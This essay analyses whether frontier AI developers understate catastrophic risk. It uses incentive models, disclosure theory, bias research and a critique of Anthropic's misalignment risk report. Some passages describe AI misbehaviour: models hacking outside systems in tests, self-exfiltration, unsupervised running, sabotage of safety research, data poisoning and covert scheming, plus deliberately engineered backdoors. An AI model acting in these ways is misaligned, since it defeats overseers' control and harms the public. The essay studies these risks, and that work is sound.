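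Hubinger's post would have been odd marketing. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post could complicate the share sale. It also added to political alarm while Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals.

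Coxon, who had just quit his job, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Outsiders can't check one former employee's account of private conversations, but it suggests understatement rather than exaggeration. Amodei has similarly accused the whole industry of lying about AI's risks for too long (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

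Estimates from people outside the companies are also evidence that figures like Hubinger's are not mere salesmanship. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher who left Google in 2023 and has no model to sell, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, though he could be wrong.

The evidence for the capture theory is mixed. Anthropic backed SB 53, whose main duties apply to Anthropic but not to most startups. The law would therefore be an odd way to crush small competitors, though it could burden large rivals with weaker safety programmes. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the bill when AI regulation was very unpopular. He also says that supporting export controls and refusing to sell to China-based companies are among the safety measures that have cost Anthropic money. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior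 motive for each. Export controls, for example, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress fits the theory better, at least as Nathan Calvin describes it. He complained that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it enormously hard for the federal government to block a model. A company that wants such a law has a reason to describe AI as dangerous enough to need national rules, but its own models as too safe to block. Mowshowitz, who is less harsh, calls the draft a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, though he doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

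### What one company tells different audiences

People at Anthropic have put the risk at 25%, at more than 10% and at "low", and the company has warned investors about it without giving a number. These statements mostly concern different things, so they are less inconsistent than they look.

The 25% figure is the vaguest. At an event in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no time frame, and "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably expressing rough concern rather than making a careful forecast. Nolan later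 described Amodei's range of 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower event than things going "really, really badly".

Hubinger's estimate is for a definite event by a deadline. It covers AI from any developer, including systems not yet built. His main fear is that future systems will improve themselves until they become an existential threat, and he considers the risk from existing models low.

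The "low" grade for misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report applies to those existing models. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, the company also graded the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

The risk can be low now and still reach 10% within a decade if it grows quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction from all developers' models is 0.1% this year and rises by half each year. By the tenth year it is about 3.8% a year, and the total over the decade is about 11%, more than half of it from the last two years. Someone who believed these figures could honestly call today's models low-risk, but could not keep saying so for ten years.

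Statements can be consistent with each other and still be slanted to suit their audiences. A forecast about AI in general doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, and it may help persuade governments to regulate the whole industry. A worse grade for Anthropic's own models could upset customers and raise questions about why the company sells them. Anthropic therefore has more freedom to sound alarmed about the future than about its current products. But an honest company might make the same statements, because future models probably will be more dangerous.

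Anthropic described the same events differently to different audiences. In a letter to Congress, it attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration, and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Its August risk report gave uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests as one reason for raising the misalignment grade. In its prospectus, it disclosed the break-ins to investors but said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

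These accounts don't flatly contradict each other. A badly configured test can give a model access to real systems, and what the model does with that access can still be worrying. But Anthropic gave its most reassuring account to the people who could pass new laws, and its retreat from the letter suggests the reassurance went too far.

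## When understating pays, in a simple model

A developer deciding whether to admit a high risk can compare two costs. Its staff have privately concluded that a new model is above a risk threshold. If the developer reports this, it must delay the model, which costs it an amount *D*. If it reports a risk below the threshold, it releases the model on time, but with probability *q* someone proves the report false and the developer pays a penalty *F*. On average, the false report costs *q* times *F*. A developer that cares only about money will therefore understate the risk when

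*D* > *qF*

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) derives essentially the same condition for people who break the law. In its model, someone who has done harm can confess and pay a fixed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. People confess only if the fixed sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The government sets both sanctions, so it can always make the sanction for confessing low enough to meet this condition. It has less control over *D*, because much of the cost of a delay comes from rivals who keep selling.

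### A delay against a fine

A developer just large enough to fall under the main duties of New York's RAISE Act has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Even if the state is certain to catch the developer, the expected fine is less than one day's revenue.

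But a delay costs a company only part of its revenue, because its older models keep earning money and some customers will wait for the new one. If the delay costs a tenth of revenue, *D* is about $137,000 a day, or $4.1 million for a 30-day delay. The maximum first fine equals the loss from about a week of delay.

A fine is also far from certain. Somebody has to discover the falsehood, the attorney general has to sue, and the court has to reject the defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 50%, *q* is 5% and the expected fine is $50,000, about the cost of nine hours of delay. *F* would have to exceed $82 million for honesty to be cheaper.

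New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At a 5% chance of detection, even the original first fine would have deterred understating only if it avoided less than four days of delay. The maximum fine also doesn't rise with company size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose more than $1 million if a delay cost it 1% of one day's revenue.

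However, the fine may be the smallest part of *F*. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but investors can still sue under securities law, and customers and researchers can leave. For a company worth $2 trillion, a scandal that lowered its share price by 1% would cost shareholders $20 billion. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is $1 billion, which could easily exceed the cost of a month's delay. But an honest report of high risk might also lower the share price, and that loss would not depend on the chance of detection.

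OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 suggests that something besides fines matters, since a company that feared only a $1 million fine would probably not have stopped any training. OpenAI's executives may have thought the danger was real. The inequality leaves out that motive unless *F* includes the discomfort of lying about something that could kill people.

### Why outcomes rarely expose a false figure

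Because catastrophes are so rare, events may take a very long time to expose a false estimate, which keeps *q* low.

Suppose a model's true risk of causing a catastrophe is 1% a year and its developer reports 0.01%. There is a 90% chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years. An executive who leaves after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before any catastrophe.

Each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence for the developer's false figure, because such a year has a probability of 99.99% under that figure and 99% under the true one. After *n* such years, the record favours the false figure by (0.9999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1. This ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about 300 years, and the record would then strongly support a figure that was a hundred times too low. If the true risk is 1% a year, the probability of going that long without a catastrophe is about 5%.

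If only a catastrophe could expose the false report, *q* would be at most 1% a year, and a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of at most $10,000 a year. Serious deterrence therefore has to come from people who can see the evidence before a disaster, such as employees and outside reviewers.

### Adding a second developer

The cost of delay depends on what rivals do. In this example, two developers, A and B, both privately believe that their new models are above the threshold. The payoffs below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, relative to a case where both developers release on time and there is no danger or penalty.

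If both developers report honestly, both delay and each loses only 2, since customers have nowhere better to go. A developer that delays alone loses 10, and its rival gains 3. A false report carries an expected penalty of 1. Each dangerous model released adds an expected loss of 5 for each developer, because a disaster caused by either could ruin the whole industry.

| | B reports honestly | B understates |
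|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −15, B: −3 |
| **A understates** | A: −3, B: −15 | A: −11, B: −11 |

If A is sure what B will do, its best choice is to do the same. When B is honest, A loses 2 by being honest and 3 by understating. When B understates, A loses 15 by being honest and 11 by understating. Because honesty saves A only 1 in the first case but adds 4 to its loss in the second, A will report honestly only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that B will understate. B reasons the same way about A. Two developers that would both prefer mutual honesty can therefore end up losing 11 each because neither trusts the other enough.

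Trust gets harder with more competitors. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of understating, and one such rival is enough to leave an honest developer worse off, the developer's risk is 5% with one rival and 23% with five. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

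The table assumes that each dangerous release gives both developers an expected loss of 5. If that loss were less than 4, understating would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If it were more than 9, honesty would be. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a much fuller model, in which two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that permanently ends profits for both. When the risk is low, the model predicts that the firms will race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

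In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how fast to develop AI but don't issue risk reports, and in the basic version each firm can see how capable the other's models are. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Understated risk reports could plausibly have a similar effect by helping a developer hide how capable its models are.

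In theory, then, developers would be careful with a sufficiently frightening technology, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, a developer can't be made to pay more in damages than its assets are worth. Second, people take more risks in races than one might hope. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when the private risk could reach 90%, though they were playing a game and might be more careful with a real company.

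A rival's honesty can also affect how well a lie works. If A admits that its model is dangerous, regulators will become suspicious of B's similar model, so B gains less from a false report. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, one party's openness encourages openness in others when lying or concealment is costly, but discourages it when disclosure is the costly option. AI developers face both kinds of cost, so the theory doesn't settle which effect would be stronger.

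### What happens when readers discount every report

A false report is most useful if readers believe it. Regulators and journalists know that developers gain from low estimates, so they may discount whatever a developer publishes.

If every developer divided its private estimate by ten, a reader who knew this could multiply the published figure by ten to recover the private estimate. But an honest developer that published its true estimate of 1% would appear to believe 10%, so it would also have to divide by ten to be understood. In practice, readers don't know the right factor, and it presumably differs between companies.

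In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed party reveals to a listener when it can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it. In equilibrium, the informed party reveals only which of several bands the truth falls in. It reveals more when its interests are closer to the listener's.

An example shows why the bands can be so wide. Risk runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards that match the risk, while the developer always wants them 0.1 weaker. At most two grades can then carry information, with "low" covering everything from 0 to 0.7 and "high" covering the rest. The regulator requires safeguards suited to the middle of the reported band, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose model has a risk of 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so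 it doesn't care which grade it gives. Developers of safer models prefer to say "low", and developers of riskier ones prefer "high".

A third grade of "very low" would not help, because too many developers would claim it. If developers wanted safeguards weaker by 0.25 or more, even the two grades would become uninformative. The regulator in this example is never systematically deceived, but it applies the same safeguards to models with very different risks. The safest developers suffer most. A developer whose model has a risk of 0.1 has to accept safeguards suited to a risk of 0.35, so it has a strong reason to want someone to verify its claim.

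Readers' discounting of a low estimate has much less effect when a fixed rule depends on the report. If a framework requires a delay only when the developer's own estimate crosses a threshold, a low estimate avoids the delay even if every reader distrusts it, so readers' scepticism alone doesn't remove the incentive in *D* > *qF*.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, senders face no penalty for lying, whereas a developer that publishes a figure far from its own internal analysis may have to explain the difference to its staff or to a court. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies reports whose senders are penalized for moving away from a private anchor, such as the output of an internal risk model. Even a small penalty can make reports highly informative. Senders exaggerate enormously, but the amount varies systematically with the truth, so readers can infer the truth from the report. When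 interests conflict moderately, readers learn more from a verbal label combined with an anchored number than from either alone. This gives some support for requiring developers to publish numbers as well as grades.

There are two difficulties in applying this to risk reports. First, developers can't report a risk below the lowest grade on the scale. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that when lying is costly and the scale is limited, senders can bunch at its favourable end. If several developers of unequally risky models all report "very low", readers can't tell them apart. Second, Bertomeu takes the anchor as given when the sender reports, while acknowledging that the sender may have influenced it beforehand. A developer that builds its own risk model can choose assumptions that produce a low anchor, and then report it faithfully.

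### Evidence that readers can check

A developer can also publish evidence that outsiders can verify, such as test results. Economic theory is much more optimistic about this kind of disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". He therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

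By the same logic, if a developer didn't say whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, readers would assume the worst. Every developer with better results would therefore publish them, even if no law required it, and only those with the worst results would stay silent.

Grossman's argument applies only to claims that buyers can easily check later. He contrasts facts such as where a doctor went to medical school with boasts such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A probability of catastrophe is more like the boast, while a model's score on a biology test is more like the fact about medical school, at least if outsiders can rerun the test.

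Grossman suggests a warranty as a partial solution for sellers who can't prove their quality. Car buyers can't easily judge how well a factory built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. If a seller refuses to guarantee it fully, buyers should suspect a bad car. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for data leaks. A promise to pay for a catastrophe would be less convincing, since the company might not have the money.

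Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models an interested party, such as a regulated firm, with several pieces of evidence that it can conceal but not falsify. The firm discloses everything relevant if the decision-maker can detect any concealment and examine all the evidence, but shows only the most favourable pieces if the decision-maker can absorb just a few. A developer that has run 200 tests could likewise fill its summary with the ten most reassuring results. A reader who knows the total should assume that none of the other 190 results was more reassuring than the least reassuring of the ten, but a reader who doesn't know it can't draw that conclusion.

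Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer that redacts part of a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. But a developer can leave a test out of its summary without redacting anything, so readers may never learn that the test took place.

Disclosure can fail even if nobody lies. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In one, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

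For example, suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and half of developers run a test that shows whether their model is. Developers that get a good result publish it, and everyone else says nothing. Of the silent developers, a third have a bad result and the rest never ran the test, so a reader should put the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous at two in three. For a developer with a bad result, this is worse than the average of one in two, but much better than if readers knew that everyone had run the test, because they would then be certain its model was dangerous.

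Developers also have innocent reasons to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company uses its unreleased models could reveal its research strategy to competitors. The same details could attract regulators' attention if they showed that the models work with little human oversight. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a gap in a report. Requiring every developer to run certain tests and list them all would remove much of this ambiguity, even if some results went only to a regulator.

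### Changes that reverse the result

Understating pays in the two-developer game largely because an honest report delays only the developer that makes it. That would change if one honest report delayed every similar model until regulators had reviewed them all. In the table, A would then lose 2 by reporting honestly, whatever B did. It would lose 3 by understating if B was honest and 11 if B also understated, so honesty would be the better choice in both cases. But a regulator would have to act against a company that still says its model is safe, which would be difficult.

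Legal protection could also lower *D*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe-harbour provisions, which reduce penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants warned that without such protection, people who discover a dangerous scenario before a remedy exists may have strong reasons to suppress it. A safe harbour reduces the legal penalties for candour, but a developer that is delayed would still lose customers.

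The alternative is to raise *q* or *F*. If the total penalty, including damage to reputation, was $20 million, the developer facing a $4.1 million delay would report honestly once the chance of detection exceeded about 21%. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, when people can confess to acts of different severity, the best scheme checks those who admit to minor acts more often than those who admit to serious ones, and never checks those who confess to the worst act. On this reasoning, reviewers with limited time would look especially closely at models that developers had rated safe. There are still other good reasons to examine models rated dangerous, such as finding out whether the safeguards work.

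Kaplow and Shavell assume that an examination always reveals the truth. An outside reviewer can find a concealed test result, but usually can't prove that a risk estimate of 0.1% should have been 1%, so raising the fine may do little to increase *qF*.

The model's least realistic assumption may be that the developer knows the true risk and deliberately publishes a lower figure. If the developer's staff believe the low figure, *q* is close to zero no matter how large the penalty is.

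## How estimates can come out low without anyone lying

People at an AI company can sincerely believe a risk estimate that is too low. They may check alarming results more strictly than reassuring ones, or their most worried colleagues may have left. The company that releases a dangerous model may also do so because it happened to underestimate the danger.

### Checking bad news harder than good news

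*Motivated reasoning* includes the tendency to demand more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this with a fake medical test. They told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

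A safety team can do the same with a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Suppose the test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, in either direction. The team accepts a reassuring result at once, but reruns the test after an alarming one, in case something went wrong, and uses the second result. A dangerous model then passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, while a safe model fails only 4% of the time. Rerunning a surprising test is good practice, so nobody on the team would feel they had cheated. If they had rerun every test and used a third run to settle disagreements, both error rates would have fallen to about 10%.

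Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest and only just statistically significant, but the client was imaginary, and the auditors had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put them on their guard.

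A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to. Volunteers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a small company, and all read the same documents. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value, with a $3 bonus for coming close to a expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was about $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

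Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, and the form of payment made no significant difference. An AI safety researcher who owns no shares in the company might therefore still be biased in its favor. But the experiment split only 56 agents across three kinds of payment, so it could easily have missed an effect of money. None of them risked punishment for a bad estimate, and some may simply have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given.

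The buyers' agents' estimates were about 30% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic risk. But such an estimate can multiply several judgements together. If five of them were each 30% too low, the result would be about a sixth of what it should be.

Moore and colleagues doubt that heavier legal penalties would do much about this, because the penalties are distant and uncertain while the client's wishes are immediate, and because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. A change in procedure looks more promising. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a lawsuit about a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and earned a reward for guessing what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than defendants'. When the students first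 had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676.

In the same researchers' earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not helped, because people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. The underlying effect seems fairly solid, since Hippel and Hoeppner repeated a related experiment from 1995 and got largely similar results (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

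Requiring developers to write out the best case against their own estimate might therefore reduce sincere error more than a larger fine would. The requirement would work less well if the company treated it as a formality. Unlike the students, a company's lawyers might have a reason to write a weak list.

Motivated reasoning can also raise an estimate. The plaintiffs and the sellers' agents erred upwards because higher estimates served their interests. A safety team whose budget grows with the perceived danger could do the same, even if the rest of the company errs downwards.

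### Who stays, and what reaches the top

People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't apply for jobs building it, and some employees who come to think so resign. This can lower a company's average estimate even if nobody lowers their own. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Their average is 2.3%. If the three most worried leave, the average of the other seven is 0.7%.

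Jacob Coxon is one researcher who resigned over such worries. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings in earlier years, though most public criticism had been of OpenAI.

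However, many worried employees stay. Evan Hubinger still led Anthropic's alignment research when he backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Safety teams attract people who are afraid of AI, and these teams do much of the work on risk.

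Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not low by outside standards. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the figures don't suggest that resignations have left only optimists at Anthropic.

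Resignations may skew the remaining staff's views of their own employer more than their views of AI in general. Coxon described a theory at Anthropic that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of building extremely powerful AI safely. Believing this gives employees a reason to stay, however frightened they are of AI, and they have a reason to leave once they stop believing it. Those who remain could therefore be pessimistic about AI in general but too optimistic about their own company's safeguards. This would matter most when a company relies on its employees' judgement, as Anthropic did when it surveyed staff about whether a model could replace researchers.

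A risk estimate can also shrink as it passes up a hierarchy. If a tester puts a risk at 1%, and each of four managers cuts the estimate by a third because the person below seems slightly alarmist, the chief executive hears about 0.2%. NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle to be far lower than many of its engineers did.

There is little public evidence of this inside AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outsiders relying on public information usually can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. If Marks is right that concern increases with seniority, the doubts are reaching executives, and any softening is more likely to happen between them and the public, which is where Coxon said it happens.

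Penalties for false statements don't correct for who works at a company, because the seven remaining researchers in the example would be telling the truth as they saw it. Softening is a little easier to investigate because it can leave a record. An investigator who found 1% in the tester's notes and 0.2% in the final report could ask who had changed the figure. But each of the four managers could honestly answer that they had made one small, reasonable correction.

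### When the most optimistic developer acts alone

Even if developers' estimates of the danger are unbiased, the developers that go ahead will tend to be those that underestimate it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, so the planet cools anyway.

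In their model, each of *N* agents wants to act only if acting would benefit everybody. Each agent's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error. If acting would really be harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

When the true value is one standard deviation below zero and the errors are normally distributed, each agent has about a 16% chance of acting. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 58%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

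Suppose five developers independently estimate a risk whose true value is 1%. Their estimates are typically off by a factor of ten and are as likely to be too high as too low. More precisely, the base-10 logarithm of each estimate follows a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the true risk, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the centre, and 10 to the power of 1.16 is about 15. So the most optimistic developer will typically estimate the risk at about 0.07%, a fifteenth of its true value. If only that developer deploys, it will expose the public to a 1% risk while sincerely believing the risk is 0.07%.

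Real developers will often be wrong in the same direction, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire from one another. The table gives the typical factor by which the lowest estimate falls short, depending on how much of the variance in the developers' errors is common to all of them.

| Developers | Nothing shared | Half shared | 90% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
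| 5 | 15 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 35 | 12 | 3.1 |

Shared evidence weakens the curse a lot, but it also means that a single mistake can make all five developers' estimates too low at once.

The calculation also assumes that only the most optimistic developer deploys. At present all the leading developers release models, so the public sees more than the lowest estimate. The curse matters more when one company takes a step that others hold back from, such as removing a safeguard or letting AI models run research with little supervision. If companies decide mainly on commercial grounds, it matters less, because the first to act may not have the lowest estimate.

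A developer that understood the curse could correct for it by multiplying its risk estimate by 15 if it knew that it was the most optimistic of the five. It could also demand a wider margin of safety before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, agents should act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two of them, and at least one standard deviation when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the curse doesn't afflict all agents, since rational ones allow for their own fallibility. That is right in principle, but a company would have to raise its own risk estimate, at its own expense, because its rivals were more worried. Motivated reasoning would make it easy to find excuses not to.

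Bostrom and colleagues go further and propose that agents in this position should generally become less willing to act alone. The case for this rule is weaker than the mathematics suggests. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. A lone dissenter, such as a developer that thinks a safeguard is useless, is sometimes right.

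Penalties for false statements can't help in the five-developer example, because every developer reported what it believed. A regulator could do more by collecting estimates from all five, including those that held back, and asking the most optimistic one to explain why its estimate is lower than the others.

Competition can make the leading developer less careful as well as more optimistic. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

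In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

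This model assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their AI is, so it explains why they skimp on safety but not why they would misjudge a risk. In reality, the two problems could compound each other. A team that underestimates the danger sees less need for precautions, so it cuts more of them and is more likely to finish first.

The model also shows how the obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse, having developers share what they know, could increase the risk. If every team can see every other team's capability, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. Ideally, developers would share evidence of danger without revealing how advanced their AI systems are, but this is hard when the same evidence, such as a score on a hacking test, measures both danger and capability.

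## Which scenarios are counted and what is assumed about them

Optimism can lower a risk estimate through the choices a developer makes. Two of the most important are which routes to catastrophe to count and what to assume about each. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report explains both in detail, which makes it a good case to study. That detail also makes it much easier to criticise than a report that gave only a grade.

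### How Anthropic adds up the risk

The 186-page report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter is the most formal and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic tries to estimate how much catastrophic harm to expect from "misaligned computations" in these models with safeguards in place. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. This includes scheming that shows no outward sign.

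Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight named pathways + risk through unnamed pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

In the eight named pathways, a model could put too little effort into safety research or actively undermine it. It could plant weaknesses in code or poison training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unsupervised on Anthropic's own computers. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Misalignment is *deliberately engineered* if a person or another AI system introduced it on purpose.

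Anthropic then splits the risk through named pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. *Known* misalignment is the kind that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

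Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The probability of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave. It considers the expected harm low because the misbehaviour seemed to come from the models trying too hard to finish a task.

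Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these formulas are accounting identities. They hold whatever the true values are, so they don't help in finding those values. All the judgement is in the words in the table and in the two parts of the total that the table leaves out.

Anthropic spends about 36 pages on the claims behind the named pathways, two on the unnamed ones and less than one on engineered misalignment, but the two shorter parts matter more than their length suggests. Anthropic grades the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts. As Mowshowitz notes, the total therefore has to be at least "low", however small the other risks are.

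On engineered misalignment, it argues that a saboteur would struggle to keep a dangerous hidden tendency from being detected, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But as Mowshowitz points out, someone could introduce a flaw for a modest purpose and get a much worse result. For example, an employee who secretly trained a model to favour his own investments might also teach it to deceive its overseers.

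### What the report leaves out

Cyberattack has no chapter and no grade, even though Anthropic cited hacking incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment grade in August. Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack is rarely catastrophic enough by itself. That argument may be right by Anthropic's own definition of catastrophe, but it is harder to accept under California's much lower threshold.

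Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and publishes results when it releases the models. It reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. But test scores don't measure how likely a catastrophic attack is. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its priority threats, so someone at the company may have assessed the danger despite the gap in the risk report.

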